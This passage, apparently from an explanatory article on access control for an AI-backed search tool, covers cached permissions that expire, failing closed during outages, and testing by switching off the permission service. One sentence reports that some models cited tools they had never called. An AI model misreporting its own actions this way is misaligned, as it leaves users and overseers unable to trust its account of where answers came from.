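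The company can make such outages rarer by distributing permissions in advance. AWS sends credentials to programs on its servers ahead of time and keeps them valid for many hours, so the programs keep working if the distribution system breaks. A search server could similarly hold a copy of Priya's permissions that expires after an hour. Users wouldn't notice short outages, but, as with permissions copied into an index, a revoked permission could keep working for up to an hour. An operator might accept this for project files and require a live check for personnel records. If the copy expires during an outage, the search has to fail closed.

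The application, not the model, should write the label that names the path, because Soni found that some models cited tools they had never called. For Priya, the label might read "Saved answer from 2 October. The finance index is unavailable." If she copies the $380,000 figure into a report, she will know from the label to check it later.

The company can test the arrangement by switching off the permission service in a copy of the system and asking Priya's question through each path. Every path should return the fixed message, and any path that returns an invoice is skipping the permission check.
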